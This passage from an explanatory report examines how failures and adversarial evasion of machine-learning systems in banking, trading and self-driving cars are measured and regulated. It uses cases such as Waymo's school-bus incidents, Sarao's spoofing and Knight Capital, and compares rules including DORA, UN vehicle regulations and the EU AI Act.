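Teams ranked higher if they used fewer queries, so the winners took their time and waited to see how their rivals did. A criminal would probably prefer the third-placed contestant's method, which needed nearly twice as many queries but finished a month earlier. The number of queries can therefore be a poor guide to the work an attack takes, although researchers often use it to measure how demanding an attack is.

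Researchers could measure the effect of agents by repeating such a competition with two equally skilled groups, giving agents to only one, and comparing the hours and money each group spent per successful evasion. Until someone does this, any claim that agents have reduced the time and money needed for evasion tenfold, or not at all, is a guess.

### Waymo and the school buses

Most recorded failures of driving systems involve no attacker. The case of Waymo's robotaxis and American school buses is especially useful because we can follow it from the first reports, through a repair, to a new investigation.

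In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Other vehicles must wait while a stopped bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. A software fault could make a Waymo car set off again after slowing or stopping, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one incident in Austin, Texas, a car moved off while a pupil was still crossing the road.

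Waymo told the regulator that it had updated the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025. It filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles on 10 December. These dates come from *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the regulator's filing.

By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 times that Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Austin's evidence came from cameras mounted on the buses. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo had already refused such a request, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens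 Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

A remote assistant's mistake caused one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. Rerunning the scene in Waymo's simulator would not reproduce this failure unless the simulation included the assistant's wrong answer. Possible fixes include better training for assistants, a clearer view of the scene, or a rule that the car waits whenever its sensors detect a stop arm.

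In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The regulator's statement shows that incidents continued after the repair, but the repair may still have made them less frequent. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before a repair and 30 in the nine months after it, 60% would have happened after the repair even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA has withheld its total, and a proper comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which has probably changed as the company's service has grown.

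Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a period without citations could still include violations that no one recorded or that the police didn't act on. The company says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident, but one incident doesn't show how often people do this. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of encounters and violations for each version of its software.

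The description of a failure can change, as it did after another Waymo incident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA initially said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The Safety Board later found that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed between that car and the one in front. Engineers who recreated the scene from the first description might have tested the wrong situation.

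Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The second figure comes from Waymo's own model of human drivers and covers only what happens once the child is visible. A careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at that time of day, which is one of the points NHTSA set out to investigate.

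### What fraud losses measure

Banks have a stronger reason than most companies to count failures, because they often have to repay customers' losses. UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, reported fraud losses of £1.17 billion for 2024. About £722 million came from payments the customer had not authorised, such as those made with stolen card details. The other £451 million came from payments that criminals had tricked customers into making. In the United States, consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses that year to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency.

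These figures aren't comparable, because the British total comes from banks and the American one comes from people who chose to file a report, which many victims don't do. For 2023, when reported losses were about $10 billion, the Commission estimated that actual losses were between $24 billion and $158 billion, depending on how much fraud went unreported.

Neither total shows how much money criminals obtained by evading a fraud model. When a customer is tricked into sending money, the real account holder makes the payment, often on their usual phone, so the model may have had nothing suspicious to detect. In other cases, the model may have flagged the payment but an employee approved it. A fall in losses doesn't prove that a model has improved, since the bank may just be refusing more honest customers. To measure evasion, a bank would have to record the model's score for each fraudulent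 payment, what the criminal had changed, and how many genuine payments the model blocked.

### Sarao and the order book

Navinder Sarao, who traded American stock-index futures from London, is the best-known case of a trader manipulating the data that trading programs use. He used software to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and to move or cancel them before anyone could accept. To other traders and their programs, the orders looked like heavy selling, and this appearance could push the price down. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the legal term for placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

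On 6 May 2010, Sarao's orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and at times made up at least a fifth of all sell orders for the contract, according to the American derivatives regulator. He only had to know that other traders paid attention to the balance between buyers and sellers. Goldblum and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness in their laboratory test, but Sarao needed no access to anyone's model. The records don't show how many of the programs he misled used machine learning.

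American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes that same afternoon, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The official report later in 2010 emphasised a very large automated sale by an investment fund and didn't mention Sarao. When the authorities charged him in 2015, they said his orders had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later analysed the market data and concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused it. His guilty plea established that he manipulated the market, but his role in the crash is disputed, so testers who use the crash to estimate the damage from spoofing may get the wrong answer.

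### Knight Capital's eighth server

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 through a software installation error rather than an attack. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new order-handling software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused an old on-off setting, which on the eighth server still activated a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier. That function kept sending orders because it no longer detected that earlier ones had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

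Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Employees then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

Knight's new software could have passed an adversarial test because the fault lay in its installation. Comparing the software on all eight servers would have revealed the missing copy, and an automatic limit on Knight's total orders would have reduced the loss even if nobody had found the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

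## What firms say they test and what rules require

The rule that Knight Capital broke requires American brokers to control the orders their systems send, but it does not require them to attack a trading program to see how it fails. Firms can run such tests voluntarily, but few publish the results, so most evidence on how common the tests are comes from surveys and interviews.

### What practitioners report

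For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms and two banks. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack and said they lacked the tools to do so. The paper's introduction reports 25 of 28, but its results support 22 of 25. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted such attacks.

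Each organisation also named the attack that would hurt it most. Ten named poisoning, six named model theft, and only two named adversarial examples. None named physical attacks, possibly because none worked with cars or drones.

These interviews, now more than six years old, covered mostly American and European organisations and no start-ups. They show that many security-conscious organisations were unprepared in 2020, but not how many are unprepared now.

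*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that published attacks need with the access that 271 people who work with AI said outsiders had to their systems. The table shows the results for black-box evasion.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
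| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems have a query limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems. Only 4.1% of respondents said outsiders could both see the model itself and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires.

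Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report noticeably tighter access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed to make systems more secure. The data don't fully support this, because a firm may have good commercial reasons for open access. A company that sells predictions, for example, has to let customers submit queries.

### The limits of volunteers and self-reports

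Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample. They recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online groups, including one for machine-learning security. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

About 13 respondents (4.8%) worked for finance or insurance companies, and about 25 worked in the car industry. Both groups are too small to support conclusions about banks or carmakers.

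Survey answers are also limited by what respondents know. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate the detectability of attacks from 1 to 100, but dropped the question because the answers varied too widely to be informative. A developer may also wrongly believe that outsiders can't reach a model.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, but they tested six such links. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. After a standard correction for multiple tests, neither of the two links with a security background remains significant.

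### The newest survey of financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, which may account for some of the increase. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, so the finding that 80% had deployed AI agents describes about 84 firms.

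Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those most important to the business, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A bank can't run a white-box test on a supplier's model without the supplier's help. Only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

These figures measure how much firms use AI and depend on suppliers, but not whether they test their models against attacks.

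The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice partly from the regulator's own supervision. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems and keep fallback options. The FCA's examples of poor practice include firms that launched automated customer services without enough testing. These examples show that inadequate testing happens, but not how common it is.

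### Attack exercises under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. In these exercises, testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack the firm. Supervisors choose the firms, mainly large or systemically important ones, and each must normally hold an exercise at least every three years. An exercise at a bank works as follows:

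1. A small team inside the bank plans the exercise in secret. It must cover several or all of the bank's critical functions, and the authority approves the exact scope.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
3. Testers carry out selected scenarios against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know that the attack is a test.
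4. The testers and defenders write reports, then go through the attack together to find out what the defenders missed.
5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority certifies that the exercise followed the rules.

A bank can receive the certificate even if the attack succeeded. DORA also requires firms to check that they have fully dealt with the weaknesses their tests reveal, but it lets them choose the method, so they don't have to repeat the attack. The next full exercise may be three years away.

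An exercise can meet all these requirements without testing the bank's fraud model. For example, testers acting as a criminal group that wants to send money from the bank's payment system might steal an employee's password, enter the system and stop once they have shown that they could create a payment. The fraud model then never receives a payment to score. The exercise also doesn't cover a thief with stolen card details, who doesn't need to break into the bank. To test the model against this kind of fraud, the bank could let testers make increasingly suspicious payments from accounts set up for the exercise, but DORA doesn't specifically require this.

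EU rules for algorithmic trading have a similar gap. Firms must test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. The test shows whether the system can cope with a busy market, but not whether misleading orders like Sarao's would fool it.

### Model-risk guidance in the United States and Britain

Banks also have to manage the risk that a model gives wrong answers even when no one has broken into it. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models, including machine-learning models for fraud and credit, but not systems of fixed rules. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion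 in assets.

A bank that follows the guidance checks whether a model's design makes sense, compares its outputs with what later happened, and monitors it as customers and markets change. Comparing a fraud model's scores with later fraud reports can reveal a weakness, but only after criminals have exploited it.

The agencies suggest several kinds of test, such as trying the model on data from a later period, but don't mention attacking it. They came closer to adversarial testing in their 2011 guidance, where they told banks to identify situations in which a model performed poorly or became unreliable. The new version refers more generally to finding a model's limitations and errors. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough authority to get it changed. A bank could include adversarial testing in that review.

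The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). More changes may follow, since KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' AI models, including generative AI and agents.

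The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own principles, Supervisory Statement 1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Supervisors expect these banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and deal with any weaknesses found. The principles don't prescribe an adversarial test.

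The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants objected to traditional validation's emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is increasingly difficult with complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole AI systems, which would bring model-risk work closer to adversarial testing. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

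Financial firms also use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in their ordinary software. The FCA reviewed this work in September 2026 and introduced no new rules, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026). Finding these weaknesses can make a bank harder to break into without showing whether its fraud model is easy to fool.

### Vehicle security and safety

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of car before selling it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample vehicle to check that the documented measures are in place. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on its monitoring, including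 any new attacks it has found.

An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider. One is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor. It does not list altered or invented road signs. A manufacturer could include them in its own risk assessment, but a car might also gain approval without being tested on the kinds of signs that fooled production cars in Ma and colleagues' study.

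UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The official tests include vehicles that cut in. A formula separates the cut-ins after which the car must avoid a collision from those that leave too little time. If the other vehicle has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid hitting it when

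time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is the time allowed for the system to respond. A car travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than about 1.18 seconds.

This rule addresses unavoidable crashes, a problem for which Mei and colleagues used a rule-based expert driver. But the official testers choose from standard situations instead of searching for the one that the car being tested handles worst.

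In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general. It would require audits, tests, monitoring on the road and a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out its evidence that the system is safe. It could not take effect before 2027.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without an attack or a broken part, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the system and evaluate it again. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. This process is close to the adversarial testing cycle, but a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

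Dividing the work this way can cause problems because the same weakness in a detector may make it fail on both a faded stop sign, which falls under the first standard, and a stop sign with an attacker's sticker, which falls under the second. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams needs to make sure the teams share their findings.

The United States has no equivalent system of approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later.

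### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives all three fields a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. A bank or carmaker can use it to look for gaps in a threat model, but it is voluntary and has no pass mark.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is unusual among the legal rules because it names adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and their providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks such as poisoning and evasion. Grosse and colleagues consider "where appropriate" crucial because outsiders' access varies widely between systems. But a provider can also use those words to justify doing little.

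The duty covers the systems in this field very unevenly:

| System | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk, so Article 15 will apply |
| Fraud detection | Excepted from the entry on credit scoring |
| Trading models | Not on the high-risk list |
| Intrusion and malware detectors | Generally outside the high-risk list if used only for cybersecurity |
| Self-driving vehicles | Mainly under vehicle-approval law, though the EU must consider the Act's requirements when it writes new vehicle rules |

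The high-risk list leaves out fraud models, even though they face deliberate attackers every day. The list is mainly meant to protect people's safety and rights, and banks already have a financial reason to stop fraud. But that reason doesn't protect honest customers from blocked payments. The exclusion may also be hard to apply when a lender uses one model both to detect false incomes and to decide who gets a loan.

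None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars remain mainly under their own rules, so the later date doesn't bring them fully under Article 15. A credit model in use before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the duty until its design changes significantly.

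### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on whether anyone has to attempt an attack, what happens to the findings and who sees them.

| Rule | Attack required? | Fix and retest required? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA exercises | Yes, on live systems | Fix and check, but no repeat of the full attack | The firm, its testers and the authority |
| US model-risk guidance | No | Recommended only | The bank, and supervisors who examine it |
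| UK model-risk principles | No | Supervisors expect banks to deal with weaknesses | The bank, and supervisors who examine it |
| UN Regulation 155 | Security tests, but no set attack on the driving model | The manufacturer must show that its protection works | The approval authority |
| UN Regulation 157 | Set driving situations, but no search for the worst one | The car must pass to gain approval | The approval authority |
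| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards, but not for deliberate attacks | Yes, if the manufacturer follows the standard | The manufacturer decides |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Tests, but no set attack | Providers must correct a system that breaks the rules | The provider, and authorities on request |

DORA most clearly requires firms to attempt an attack, but on the whole organisation, so they may learn nothing about a particular model. Article 15 applies to the model itself but doesn't specify an attack. A provider of a credit-scoring system normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. It could therefore report good results from an image-style attack even if nearly all the altered loan applications were invalid, as in FraudBench.

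The rules on repairs would also let a bank retest a repaired model with only the original attack. None specifically requires an adaptive attack, such as the one that defeated the malware defence PAD-SMA.

Most of the results stay confidential, with good reason, since a detailed report on a successful attack would help criminals. But if two banks buy the same fraud model, one may never learn of a weakness that the other has found. Supervisors are better placed to notice shared weaknesses. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses. This would be especially useful if near misses included payments that got past a bank's fraud model but failed a later check.
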